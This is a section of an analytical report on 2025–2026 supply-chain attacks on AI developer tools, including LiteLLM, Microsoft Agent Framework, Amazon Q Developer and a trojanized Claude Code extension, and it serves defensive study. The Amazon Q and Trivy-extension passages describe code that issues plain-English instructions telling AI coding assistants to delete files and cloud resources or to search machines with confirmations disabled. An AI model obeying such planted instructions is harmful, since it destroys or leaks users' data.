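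Unlike Drift's customers, Vercel had apparently never onboarded the provider that was compromised, Context.ai. Context.ai says that Vercel was not a customer, and that Vercel's settings let an employee grant broad access to Vercel's Google Workspace without further approval. Vercel may therefore have had no review to repeat and no contract requiring Context.ai to warn it. To know which providers hold its tokens, an organisation has to check the permissions its employees have granted as well as its list of suppliers.

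Drift's tokens gave access to data that customers kept in Salesforce and, in a few cases, email, whereas the token stolen from Context.ai was the first step into Vercel's own systems. Vercel is itself a provider, whose npm packages other developers build into their software. Vercel checked these packages with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket and found no sign of tampering. Its customers could keep using the same versions, but some had to replace their credentials because of the compromise of an AI tool they had never installed.

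## LiteLLM: a breach that began at the provider's own supplier

LiteLLM is free software that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each expect requests in a slightly different format, so a developer who wants to switch between their models would normally write separate code for each. With LiteLLM, the developer writes every request in OpenAI's format and the software translates it. According to LiteLLM's documentation, this works for more than 100 models. Some organisations use LiteLLM as a library inside one program, while others run it as a gateway, a shared server that forwards requests from all their staff and agents.

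A gateway holds an API key for each model company it calls, and these keys are valuable because the companies use them to identify and bill customers. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* points out that a breach of the gateway exposes an organisation's accounts with all its model providers at once. Unlike Drift's customers, organisations that run LiteLLM themselves keep their keys on their own machines, so a thief has to run code on those machines to steal them. In March 2026, attackers did this by publishing two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, apparently with a credential stolen from BerriAI, LiteLLM's developer.

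### From the security scanner to the registry

BerriAI's automated build system checked its code with Trivy, a security scanner from the company Aqua Security. Attackers had already broken into Trivy's GitHub account. Akamai, a network company, reports that they exploited a badly configured workflow and stole an access token about three weeks before 19 March. Aqua disclosed a breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but this took several days. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, Aqua confirms that its clean-up was incomplete and says the attacker could have copied the new credentials using a token that still worked.

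On 19 March, the attackers released a malicious version of Trivy that collected credentials wherever it ran. They also tampered with trivy-action, a component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service. Projects usually request a version of such a component by its tag, a label that someone with enough access can move to different code. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the attackers changed 75 of 76 tags. A project could request the same version as the day before and receive malicious code.

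BerriAI used a different build service, CircleCI, and had not pinned Trivy to any version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by BerriAI's chief executive and chief technology officer, describes two further weaknesses. All the build steps shared one environment, so Trivy could read settings meant for other steps. These settings included permanent PyPI publishing credentials, which it did not need.

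BerriAI's *Security Update* says only that the company believes the compromise began with Trivy, though Ishaan Jaff called this "confirmed" in a Hacker News comment. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also states as fact that the token leaked through Trivy. But PyPI worked with BerriAI on the response and may have relied on the company for this detail, so its account is probably not independent of BerriAI's.

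Outside researchers inferred the same origin. BoostSecurity credits Rami McCarthy of the security company Wiz with connecting BerriAI's build system to the Trivy attack. McCarthy also identified Dholakia's GitHub account as a pivot in the attack. The theft very likely began with Trivy, but it is less clear whether the attackers took the PyPI token directly from the build system or through that account.

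The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 on 24 March and version 1.82.8 shortly afterwards. BerriAI's initial evidence suggests that they uploaded both directly to PyPI, bypassing the company's normal release process. The security company Endor Labs found that the malicious code was not in the public source code on GitHub, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* adds that GitHub had no matching release. Comparing the package with its source, the most promising check in the XZ Utils case, would have worked even better here.

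Researchers attribute all of the attacks to TeamPCP, largely because the malware and the servers that received stolen data matched. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that the malicious Trivy carried the same credential-stealing code. The group also altered editor extensions from the security company Checkmarx on 23 March, between the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM, and compromised the Python package of Telnyx, a telephone-services company, on 27 March. According to PyPI, such a campaign keeps going because malware on a developer's machine steals publishing credentials, which the attackers use to put malware in that developer's packages. TeamPCP targeted packages that people already used, as other attackers did with Microsoft's Agent Framework, whereas most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, which a cautious customer can avoid.

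### Code that runs whenever Python starts

HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that the malware in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Version 1.82.8 also contained a startup file, litellm_init.pth, which could run the malware even if no program loaded that component.

A program called an interpreter runs Python code. When it starts, it looks among the installed packages for files whose names end in .pth. These files normally list extra folders where Python should look for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import". This is a documented feature with legitimate uses. Because of it, anyone who had installed version 1.82.8 could trigger the theft by running an unrelated Python program in the same environment, even if they never used LiteLLM.

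The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and the keys that developers use to log in to servers. It then encrypted them and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address that looked like BerriAI's but did not belong to the company.

Checking for the malware could run it again. BerriAI told users to find their version with pip, Python's standard installer, which could trigger the malware because pip is a Python program and usually runs in the environment it inspects. After a second attack in October, the company advised users to delete the malicious files before running pip, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*.

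### Users who had never chosen LiteLLM

Most software relies on other packages, called dependencies, which the installer fetches automatically. Those packages have dependencies of their own, so someone who installs an agent framework may also get LiteLLM without having heard of it. BerriAI lists agent frameworks and MCP servers among the possible routes.

Willison (2026) reports that the developer Daniel Hnyk found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on LiteLLM. About 88% of them set no version limit that would have excluded the malicious releases. A customer who pinned the version of an agent framework, but not the versions of its dependencies, could therefore have installed the newest, malicious LiteLLM along with the approved framework. These figures do not show how many packages spread the malware, since some may have had no new installations that day.

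BerriAI's official Docker image, which bundles LiteLLM with its dependencies, was safe in March because the company had pinned the package versions it used. Whether users were exposed therefore depended on how they had installed LiteLLM.

### How a fault gave the malware away

Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, discovered the attack when his computer ran out of memory. He had been testing an MCP plugin in the code editor Cursor, and the plugin had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. The startup file launched a second Python process to steal his credentials. That process read the same startup file and launched a third, and so on until the machine became unresponsive.

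McMahon traced the problem to the new package. He used Anthropic's Claude to help confirm that the copy on PyPI was malicious, and Claude also suggested the address for reporting it. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* attributes the fault to a "sloppy hacker". Better-written malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer, though other users or an automated scanner could still have found it.

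The attackers tried to disrupt the warning. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* describes how they flooded the public report on GitHub with automated comments and used compromised maintainer accounts to close it as "not planned". BerriAI says its GitHub repository was not compromised, which seems to mean nobody had altered the main source code. But for a while, users could not rely on messages from the maintainers' accounts, where many would have looked first for advice.

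### How long the malicious versions were available

BerriAI says that the versions were live for about 40 minutes, but other accounts give between two and five hours. Integrity360's timeline and PyPI's measurements make it possible to reconstruct the day:

| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers upload version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | Attackers upload version 1.82.8 |
| 11:48 | FutureSearch discovers the malware |
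| About 11:58 | PyPI receives the first report |
| 12:44 | Attackers begin to flood the GitHub report |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the package, which stops new downloads |
| By 16:00 | PyPI and BerriAI delete both versions |

The approximate times assume that PyPI counted from the first upload. If it counted from the second, they should be 13 minutes later. NHS Digital, in an alert to British health organisations, puts the quarantine at 13:38. The longest figure, a little over five hours, runs until the files were deleted, more than two hours after the quarantine began.

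The 40-minute figure is almost certainly wrong, because it would mean that PyPI quarantined the package before FutureSearch discovered the malware. PyPI's figure of 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload deserves more weight, since PyPI controlled the quarantine. BerriAI's advice was more cautious than its estimate. It told anyone who had installed LiteLLM before 16:00 to check their systems.

The same error explains two conflicting download counts. Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads in a 46-minute window, or roughly 1,000 a minute. PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole period, or nearly 800 a minute. PyPI estimates from the usual volume of downloads that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations automatically fetched the newest version.

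Unlike the postmark-mcp downloads, most of these downloads cannot have come from mirrors, which would account for a few hundred at most by the estimate ReversingLabs cites. But a company's build servers may download the same package many times a day, so probably far fewer than 119,000 organisations were affected.

### Who lost data

In August 2026, the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive that it said came from the March attack. It linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon Web Services, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Another firm, CloudSEK, put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500. These figures are claims by security vendors, and a link to a domain is weak evidence of a breach at the company that owns it. For example, Salesforce's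 domain might appear in the archive because a small business stored the password for its Salesforce account.

An AI-generated summary in OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) says the attack also affected 434,000 software pipelines. That is more than three times PyPI's count of downloads. One download can serve several pipelines if a company keeps a local copy, but the figure is more likely a count of something else, such as individual pipeline runs or victims of other attacks in the campaign.

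Mercor, which recruits specialists to help train AI models, is one of the few companies to have publicly confirmed that the attack affected it. At the end of March it told the news site TechCrunch that it was one of thousands of affected companies, though it had no obvious way to know how many others the attack had reached. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data, but Mercor did not say in that statement whether the claim was true or what the intruders had taken.

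### What LiteLLM's security certificates were worth

BerriAI had obtained two security certifications with help from Delve, a startup that automates much of the paperwork for such audits. In the month of the attack, an anonymous critic accused Delve of fabricating evidence for its customers and using auditors who approved reports without proper checks. Delve denied this and said that independent auditors, not Delve, issued the final reports. BerriAI announced that it would repeat its certifications with Vanta, a Delve competitor, and choose its own auditor.

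If the accusation is true, customers who relied on certificates obtained through Delve had less assurance than they thought. That would not mean poor auditing caused the breach. A careful auditor might have objected to storing permanent publishing credentials where every build step could read them, but an audit that samples a company's processes could easily miss this. No annual audit could have detected the malicious version of Trivy, which appeared five days before the attack on LiteLLM. An auditor might have counted regular scanning with Trivy in BerriAI's favour.

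The other onboarding checks would have been little more useful. The publisher was genuine, and all 20 earlier PyPI releases that BerriAI later compared with their source code matched it. Questions about how BerriAI protected its publishing credentials and whether it pinned its build tools would have addressed the actual weaknesses, but few customers would think to ask them about a free package, and most of those who received LiteLLM as a dependency never reviewed it.

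### A second compromise in October

BerriAI rebuilt its release process after March. It moved security scans away from the publishing step and replaced its permanent PyPI token with short-lived credentials that PyPI issues to an approved build process. Someone using an account tied to a particular device in BerriAI's office also had to approve each release. These changes addressed the weaknesses TeamPCP had apparently exploited.

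On 21 October, attackers nevertheless published a malicious release, version 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a configuration file that BerriAI had accidentally made public in May. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff noticed the mistake, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.

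On 10 October, an intruder used the key to enter the agent system and found a GitHub token there. The system needed a token to propose code changes, but this one belonged to an owner of BerriAI's GitHub organisation and gave full control over all its repositories. The intruder used it to steal two engineers' tokens, then made the release process take its code from Berri-AI, a lookalike of the real BerriAI account. BerriAI had relaxed its approval rule that week so that any two engineers could issue urgent fixes. The intruder started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang concedes that the intruder could have used the owner's token to remove the approval rule anyway.

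BerriAI first suspected that the intruder had exploited a software flaw and found the tokens in log files. Early news reports repeated this explanation, but Wang's account, published two days after the attack, replaced it.

BerriAI acknowledged on the LiteLLM blog that its official process "built, signed and published" the October release. A valid signature therefore offered no protection, but the Docker image's build records named the lookalike account, which a check of the provenance attestation might have caught. This time the official Docker images were malicious too, so users who had been safe in March could be affected if they fetched the latest image. BerriAI says the private images it supplies to paying customers were unaffected.

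*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Inside BerriAI's own systems, the intruder had also looked mainly for keys to AI models.

Nobody has established a link between the October attack and TeamPCP, according to the consultancy Ankura (2026). The two attacks did share a cause. Aqua and BerriAI each discovered a leak and began to clean it up, but left an attacker with a working credential.

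## Microsoft Agent Framework: malicious releases under an official name

Microsoft Agent Framework is an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. Python developers install it from PyPI as the package agent-framework. On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of the package from Microsoft's own PyPI account. PyPI blocked the first after about half an hour, but the attacker could still publish and uploaded the second two minutes later.

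### Two releases in 33 minutes

The upload times below come from *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis by the security company Wiz. The times at which PyPI acted are calculated from the intervals reported in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 18:25 | Microsoft publishes version 1.26.0, the last clean release |
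| 17 November, 20:35 | The attacker uploads version 1.26.1 |
| About 21:06 | PyPI quarantines version 1.26.1 |
| About 21:08 | The attacker uploads version 1.26.2 |
| About 21:16 | PyPI removes version 1.26.2 |

Other accounts give slightly different end times. Tadros (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Was Taken Offline*, writes that both versions were gone within 41 minutes of the first upload, which matches the table. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts the end at "roughly 21:20", for a window of about 45 minutes. Read says only that neither version was available as of 21:30, probably when Wiz checked. Allowing for the two-minute gap between the versions, customers could download a malicious release for about 39 minutes.

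PyPI acted much faster here than in March, when it took about two and a half hours to quarantine LiteLLM. Several security companies reported the Microsoft releases almost immediately, whereas the first LiteLLM warning came from a single user.

### Why removing the first release was not enough

Quarantining a release doesn't revoke the publishing credential used to upload it. The security company StepSecurity points out in Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* that the second upload showed the attacker still had access.

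The second release could also have misled customers who had heard about the first. Providers often fix a bad release by publishing a new one with a higher version number, so 1.26.2 could easily have looked like Microsoft's fix. Systems that automatically fetched the newest version would have installed it anyway.

The attacker had also changed the malware. Read found that version 1.26.2 used different file names, so a customer who searched only for the first version's files would have missed it. The new version also looked for more kinds of credentials. The attacker had probably prepared it before PyPI blocked the first, because two minutes is very little time to make and test these changes. ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales* instead interprets the new names as a sign that the attacker was adapting in real time.

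It is unclear how long the attacker kept this access. According to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*, PyPI later quarantined the publisher as well, but researchers assumed the attacker could still release packages. They based this on the upload of version 1.26.2, which shows only that the attacker had access at 21:08. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* found five days later that PyPI still listed 1.26.0 as the newest version, so the attacker had either lost access or stopped using it.

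Microsoft had faced a similar attack earlier that year. On 19 May, attackers published three malicious versions of durabletask, another official Microsoft package on PyPI. Those versions were removed within hours. On 5 June, someone used the contributor account from the May attack to plant malware in a Microsoft code repository. StepSecurity concludes that either some of the contributor's credentials had not been replaced or malware had infected the contributor's computer again. Wiz has not linked the durabletask attack to the one in November.

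Checking the publisher's identity would not have helped in either case. SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet attacks, observed during the May campaign that a release from a legitimate account is not necessarily legitimate.

### Why customers' agents kept working

The agent-framework package mainly installs other packages, including agent-framework-core, which contains the framework's central code. The malicious versions still installed Microsoft's genuine core package, version 1.26.0, so customers' agents ran normally. Meanwhile, a startup file like the one in LiteLLM 1.82.8 launched the malware whenever Python started.

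The malware was also less likely to cause a fault that would expose it. Unlike LiteLLM's, it set a marker to avoid launching endless copies of itself, and it ignored any errors. Its file names made it look like a diagnostic feature. A customer who only checked that the agent still worked after the update would have approved it.

### Theft by requesting new tokens

Like the LiteLLM malware, the program collected passwords and keys that were already on the machine. It read environment variables, including those of up to 300 other running programs, and copied credential files. It also requested new access tokens from cloud services.

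Many organisations use such tokens to avoid storing permanent passwords. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, can give a machine a "managed identity". When a program on that machine needs access to a service such as a database, it requests a token from Azure, which issues one based on the machine's identity instead of a password.

Build services such as GitHub Actions work similarly. A running job can get a short-lived, signed statement of its identity, which Azure will exchange for an access token if the customer has configured Azure to trust that job.

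Avoiding permanent passwords protects a customer against someone who copies an old key from a file. It protects much less against malicious code already running on the machine or inside the job, because that code can make the same requests as the legitimate software. The malware requested managed-identity tokens for 12 kinds of Azure resource, including Key Vault, where organisations store passwords and keys. Version 1.26.2 also requested identity statements from GitHub Actions.

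Replacing stored passwords is therefore not enough. StepSecurity warns that replacing them does not cancel identity tokens already issued. If the malicious package is still installed, it can request new tokens the next time Python starts. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that a build system able to request new tokens "is itself a credential". Customers also need to review what that system's identity is allowed to do.

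Removing the malware stops further requests from that machine. But an attacker with a valid token might already have used it to copy a permanent password from Key Vault, so even a token that expires within an hour could lead to lasting access.

### Attempted and confirmed thefts

StepSecurity found code that attempts to obtain tokens but has not confirmed that any service issued one. Success would have depended on the victim's setup. For example, a laptop without a managed identity could not have supplied a token for one, and a GitHub job needs permission to request an identity token.

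The request to Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build service, may never have worked. KBY Technologies, relying on a summary by the Cloud Security Alliance, reports that the security company JFrog found the request malformed, so it would have failed on any machine. This is a third-hand account, and it doesn't apply to the requests to GitHub Actions or for managed identities. JFrog also noted that an existing Azure DevOps access token would still have leaked if the customer had made it available to the build step as an environment variable.

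The evidence is better on how much data the attacker received. Both versions sent everything to a single address at webhook.site, a public service that developers use to inspect test messages, and the malware had no fallback. Read confirmed that the attacker used the service's free version, which accepts at most 100 messages per address, and that this address captured no more than 50.

These messages came from at most 50 machines, and probably fewer, because the malware could send another message each time Python started. Some may have come from researchers testing the malware. But a single message could contain credentials for an organisation's whole cloud account, so even a few victims could suffer serious harm. None of these reports names an affected organisation.

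### How many customers were exposed

Most reports mention the package's nearly 200,000 monthly downloads. Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) points out that this figure does not show how many people installed the malicious versions.

Fadilpašić offers a rough estimate based on 6,900 downloads a day:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
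| Downloads per hour | 6,900 ÷ 24 | About 287 |
| First version, 31 minutes | 287 × 31 ÷ 60 | About 148 |
| Both versions, 39 minutes | 287 × 39 ÷ 60 | About 187 |

Fadilpašić's total of around 150 therefore covers only the first version. Read's figure of 41,000 downloads a week would give a slightly lower total of about 159 for both versions.

The calculation assumes that downloads are spread evenly over the day. The attack began on a Tuesday at 15:35 New York time, when American developers were at work, so the real rate may have been higher. The calculation also includes downloads by customers who had pinned an older version and would not have received the malicious one. If 40 to 50% of installations automatically fetched the newest version, as PyPI estimated for LiteLLM, about 75 to 95 of the 187 downloads would have been malicious.

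Pinning did not necessarily protect customers who used update bots, which propose new versions of a project's packages. Tadros reports that such bots began proposing the malicious releases within six minutes. Many projects automatically test each proposal, which can install the new version before anyone has approved it. A project that kept its lock file, which records the exact versions it uses, unchanged would still have installed the clean version, so IT-Administrator goes too far in saying that lock files would not have helped.

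Mirrors and caches also complicate the count. ReversingLabs cites an estimate of 100 to 150 mirror downloads per version for npm. If that also holds for PyPI, mirror downloads alone could have exceeded the estimate of 187 without exposing any customers. But a company's local cache could have kept supplying the malicious version to its machines after PyPI removed it.

Because of these uncertainties, 187 is at best a rough guide to the attack's scale. That figure and the limit of 50 captured messages suggest that the attacker probably obtained data from dozens of machines at most, although the package was popular enough that a longer attack could have reached thousands.

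### What is known about the cause

Nobody has publicly established how the attacker got the right to publish. Read found no 1.26.1 release in Microsoft's GitHub repository and no malicious code in its main branch. Microsoft normally publishes the framework's source files and a new core package with each release, but version 1.26.1 came with neither. The attacker therefore probably built it elsewhere and uploaded it directly to PyPI, as TeamPCP apparently did with LiteLLM in March.

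The technology news site The Register suggested that someone had gained access to an administrator account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation. 24 Chasa's *Китайски хакери удариха хранилище на Microsoft чрез AI агенти* repeats this as fact, but KBY Technologies found no confirmation from anyone else. An intruder with such an account might have been able to steal a publishing credential, but a credential stolen from a developer's computer would explain the direct upload equally well.

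The 24 Chasa headline also blames Chinese hackers using AI agents. But the article mentions such hackers only in connection with an attack on a university server, and gives no evidence that they compromised Microsoft's package. According to ENTER.CO, the entry in GitHub's security advisory database does not link the package compromise to any known campaign.

Microsoft told The Register that it had made some repositories private while it investigated malicious content. The repositories for Agent Framework and ONNX Runtime, which is software for running AI models, were among those that disappeared from public view on 18 November. Neither Microsoft nor outside researchers have connected ONNX Runtime to the attack.

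Microsoft has advised affected developers to rebuild their environments and replace all credentials available there, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*. At the end of November, the company still could not say when the Agent Framework repository would reopen. While it remains closed, customers cannot compare new releases with the public source code, a check that helped Wiz's researchers identify version 1.26.1 as irregular.

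## Amazon Q and Claude Code: coding assistants altered at different points

The vendor of an editor extension writes the source code, a build service turns that code into the extension, and a marketplace delivers it to developers. In July 2025, an attacker changed the source code of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, and Amazon released the result as an official update. In October 2026, attackers put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace of Cursor, the AI code editor, without touching Anthropic's own code. Because the two attacks happened at different stages, a check that could have caught one might easily have missed the other.

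### How an outsider's code got into an official release

Amazon Q Developer comes from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Its extension for Visual Studio Code is open source, so anyone can read the code on GitHub and propose a change. A proposal normally has no effect until somebody at AWS accepts it.

The attacker avoided that step by getting a GitHub token. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the extension's build configuration contained a token with inappropriate permissions. The attacker used it to add malicious code to the repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

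A related AWS bulletin describes how such a token can leak. Some projects automatically build every proposed change to test it, so the proposed code runs on the build machine before anyone has reviewed it and may be able to read a token from the machine's memory. The person who claimed responsibility told 404 Media, the news site that broke the story, that they had proposed a change from an ordinary account and obtained administrator credentials, which is consistent with this kind of leak. A test build needs to read the source code but rarely needs to change it, so a read-only token would have stopped the attack at this step.

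The malicious code entered the repository on 13 July, and AWS released version 1.84.0 on 17 July. The code was publicly readable for those four days, but apparently nobody flagged it in time to stop the release.

AWS at first understated the incident. Its notice of 23 July, preserved in TheNote's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), described an unapproved change that someone had "attempted" and said the issue had not affected end users. A customer who read only this notice could reasonably have concluded there was nothing to remove. Two days later, AWS confirmed that it had distributed the malicious code with the extension. It told customers to remove version 1.84.0, update to 1.85.0 and do the same for any copies derived from the extension. It also published the malicious file's cryptographic hash, which customers could use to find remaining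 copies.

Nudge Security notes that users had downloaded version 1.84.0 before AWS deleted it from the extension's history. Press reports mentioned more than 950,000 installations, but that figure covers every version, not just 1.84.0.

### Why the Amazon Q attack failed

AWS says that a syntax error stopped the malicious code from executing. The official vulnerability entry, reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, says more precisely that the added code did run when the extension started, but the error prevented it from calling the Q Developer CLI, the assistant's command-line version. The harmful instruction therefore never reached the agent.

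The attacker told 404 Media that the code was deliberately defective and meant as a warning about Amazon's security. This may be true, but an attacker who had made a mistake would have good reason to say the same. Either way, AWS's controls let the code through, and customers escaped harm because it was defective.

### A harmful instruction in plain language

A conventional malicious program, such as the LiteLLM malware, contains the commands that do the damage. A scanner can search for those commands, or run the program on an isolated machine and record what it does.

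The Amazon Q attacker wrote an instruction in ordinary English. According to 404 Media, the attacker told the assistant to return the computer to a near-factory state and delete the user's files and cloud resources. The extension only had to pass this text to the assistant, which would then have worked out the deletion commands and run them with the user's permissions.

A scanner may miss such an instruction because the deletion commands do not exist until the agent writes them. Searching for suspicious phrases is unreliable because an attacker can word the same request in many ways. It also produces false alarms, since AI coding extensions contain many English instructions to a model, some of which legitimately mention deleting files. An Amazon Q extension also normally calls Amazon Q, so the call itself would not look suspicious.

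Running the extension on an isolated machine helps only if that machine has a working agent with access to a model. Even then, the agent might refuse the request on one run and obey it on the next. In version 1.84.0, the syntax error would have hidden the danger from such a test.

But an attack of this type can leave other signs. VPN Central's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack* describes how attackers published two malicious versions of the Trivy security scanner's editor extension on Open VSX on 27 and 28 February 2026. The added code prompted five AI assistants, including Claude, Gemini and GitHub Copilot, to search the developer's machine for information. HEAL Security reports that the code started each assistant with its most permissive setting so that it would not ask the user for confirmation.

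The security company Socket noticed suspicious behaviour soon after publication, and both versions were gone from Open VSX by the end of 28 February. A security scanner has little reason to launch five AI assistants with their confirmations turned off, so this attack was probably easier to spot than one in which an AI assistant calls itself. It also could only work if the developer had at least one of the five assistants installed.

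StepSecurity traced the attackers' access to a token stolen from Trivy's GitHub account. The dates suggest that the same theft later led to the malicious Trivy release and, through it, to the compromise of LiteLLM.

### The altered Claude Code extension

Cursor uses the open-source code behind Visual Studio Code and can run most of the same extensions. Microsoft's terms reserve its marketplace for its own products, so Cursor operates a separate one. SC Media reports that this marketplace has drawn on Open VSX by default since June 2025.

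According to CNA, the Cursor marketplace offered the malicious Claude Code extension for just over 11 hours on 29 October 2026, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific Time. The attackers had added code to the beginning of one file and apparently left the rest unchanged, so the assistant would have seemed normal. Their code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, even if the developer never used Claude.

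The code tried to give the attackers a lasting way to log in. It added their key to the list of keys the machine accepts for SSH, the remote-login program, and opened a connection to their server that let them reach the machine. It also set itself to restart after a reboot.

The code also sent the attackers an inventory of the machine, including the username, operating system, Git email address and public IP address. The inventory listed the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that appeared to hold passwords or keys. Calum Hall, chief executive of the security firm Phorion, which analysed the extension, told Help Net Security that the names would show the attackers which machines to go after first.

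### Why remote login failed on most machines

A computer accepts SSH logins only while its SSH service is running, and many Windows and Mac computers have it turned off. Turning it on requires administrator rights, which the extension usually lacked. The attackers also made programming mistakes. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, estensione falsa su Cursor installava backdoor SSH* reports that on Macs the code misread an error message and skipped turning on the service, while on Windows it relied on a program that standard installations do not include.

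These mistakes did not protect developers whose SSH service was already running. A Mac user who turned on remote login later would also have made the attackers' key usable. The danger fell once the hosting company took the attackers' server offline, which cut the connection and stopped the reports. But uninstalling the extension left the key and the startup scripts in place, so Cursor told users to look for an SSH key labelled "svc-telemetry", isolate any machine that had it, and replace all credentials the machine could reach.

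The figure of 5,000 users comes from Cursor. Business Today's *Cursor flags malicious Claude Code extension, up to 5,000 users affected* quotes a post on X in which Cursor wrote that the incident affected "at most 5,000 users". Bot Mutiny's *Cursor Says Malicious Claude Code Extension on Its Marketplace Tried to Install* (2026) attributes the figure to the news site BleepingComputer because Cursor's written notice gives no number. The attackers could have logged in to far fewer than 5,000 machines.

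### Which versions and which marketplace

Phorion and BleepingComputer identified only version 2.1.313 as malicious, but Cursor lists both 2.1.312 and 2.1.313. Cursor's list is more reliable because the company could check everything its marketplace had delivered, while outside researchers could examine only the copies they found. Punto Informatico's *Estensione Claude Code di Cursor installa backdoor SSH* gives 2.1.314 as the clean version.

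Cursor's notice covers Windows and macOS, but Phorion found that the code could also install itself on Linux. The attackers may have altered only the Windows and macOS editions but used one script for all systems. Linux users who updated Claude Code through Cursor that day would still be wise to check for the key.

The more serious disagreement was over where the malicious extension came from. Phorion reported finding it on Open VSX. COINTURK's *Claude Code eklentisindeki arka kapı geliştiriciler için risk oluşturdu* reports that the research group OpenSourceMalware said on 30 October it had confirmed the malicious code in the Open VSX version. If so, the attack could have spread far beyond Cursor. Open VSX also supplies Google's Antigravity, Amazon's Kiro and other editors, and it had passed 300 million downloads a month by March 2026, according to *Open VSX Registry surpasses 300 million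 monthly downloads* (Loungou, 2026).

Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold Security disputed the claim the same day, and BleepingComputer later reported that Cursor had been the only source. Cursor's investigation, summarised in TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, also found that nobody had compromised Open VSX or Anthropic's genuine extension. This finding is credible partly because it places the failure in Cursor's own systems. It is also consistent with the other companies' statements. Anthropic said its systems and employees' laptops were not compromised, and Mynavi News reports that Microsoft found no malicious copy on npm or its own marketplace.

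The early confusion may have arisen because Cursor's marketplace delivers extensions from a cache of stored copies, and a cached file can differ from the one Open VSX offers under the same name. Someone who got the extension through Cursor could easily have assumed that Open VSX had supplied the same file.

### How the attackers reached Cursor's marketplace

Cursor's first notice did not explain how the attackers had published the extension. Radar Digital's *Cursor reveals origin of the attack on the Claude Code extension* (2026) covered Cursor's fuller report on 14 November. The intrusion began at Fireworks AI, a company that Cursor used to train and run AI models.

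Fireworks exposed an access key that Cursor had issued it for a shared storage area, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code*. The attackers used the key to copy records of past coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025. The records came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor could use their data for training. Some records contained API credentials in readable form.

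The storage area was read-only, but this did little to limit the harm from the stolen key because the records contained credentials for other systems. The attackers used these to enter several of Cursor's business tools, where they found archived code, customer support data and more credentials that users had sent to support staff. The intruder in the Drift case had also searched Salesforce support records for credentials.

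One of the stolen internal credentials gave access to the marketplace. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, quotes Cursor as saying that the attacker used it to place the altered copies "directly on the cache". The attacker needed at least two sets of credentials besides the Fireworks key, so the headline could mislead. Cursor says the exposed API credentials affected fewer than 0.01% of its customers. That leak was enough to endanger up to 5,000 people, most of whom probably had no data in the stolen records.

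Cursor may have had a chance to stop the attack earlier. TecnoAndroid reports that the company noticed unusual activity, cancelled the Fireworks key and replaced the exposed credentials, but the attackers already had a credential that could publish extensions. If the events happened in that order, Cursor's clean-up was incomplete, as Aqua's and BerriAI's had been. Network Security Magazine lists the same measures without dates, so Cursor may have taken some of them after the marketplace attack. Cursor detected the last malicious activity on 1 November, three days after the altered extension appeared.

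Network Security Magazine also connects the breach at Fireworks to data thefts at Uber and Notion. Wiz groups the Cursor attack with others on AI developer platforms under the name "Black October".

A customer who had vetted Anthropic would have found nothing wrong, because the weakness was at the distributor and one of its suppliers. Even a customer who had also vetted Cursor might not have asked which companies it used to train models, since training has no obvious connection to delivering extensions.

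### Different checks for different alterations

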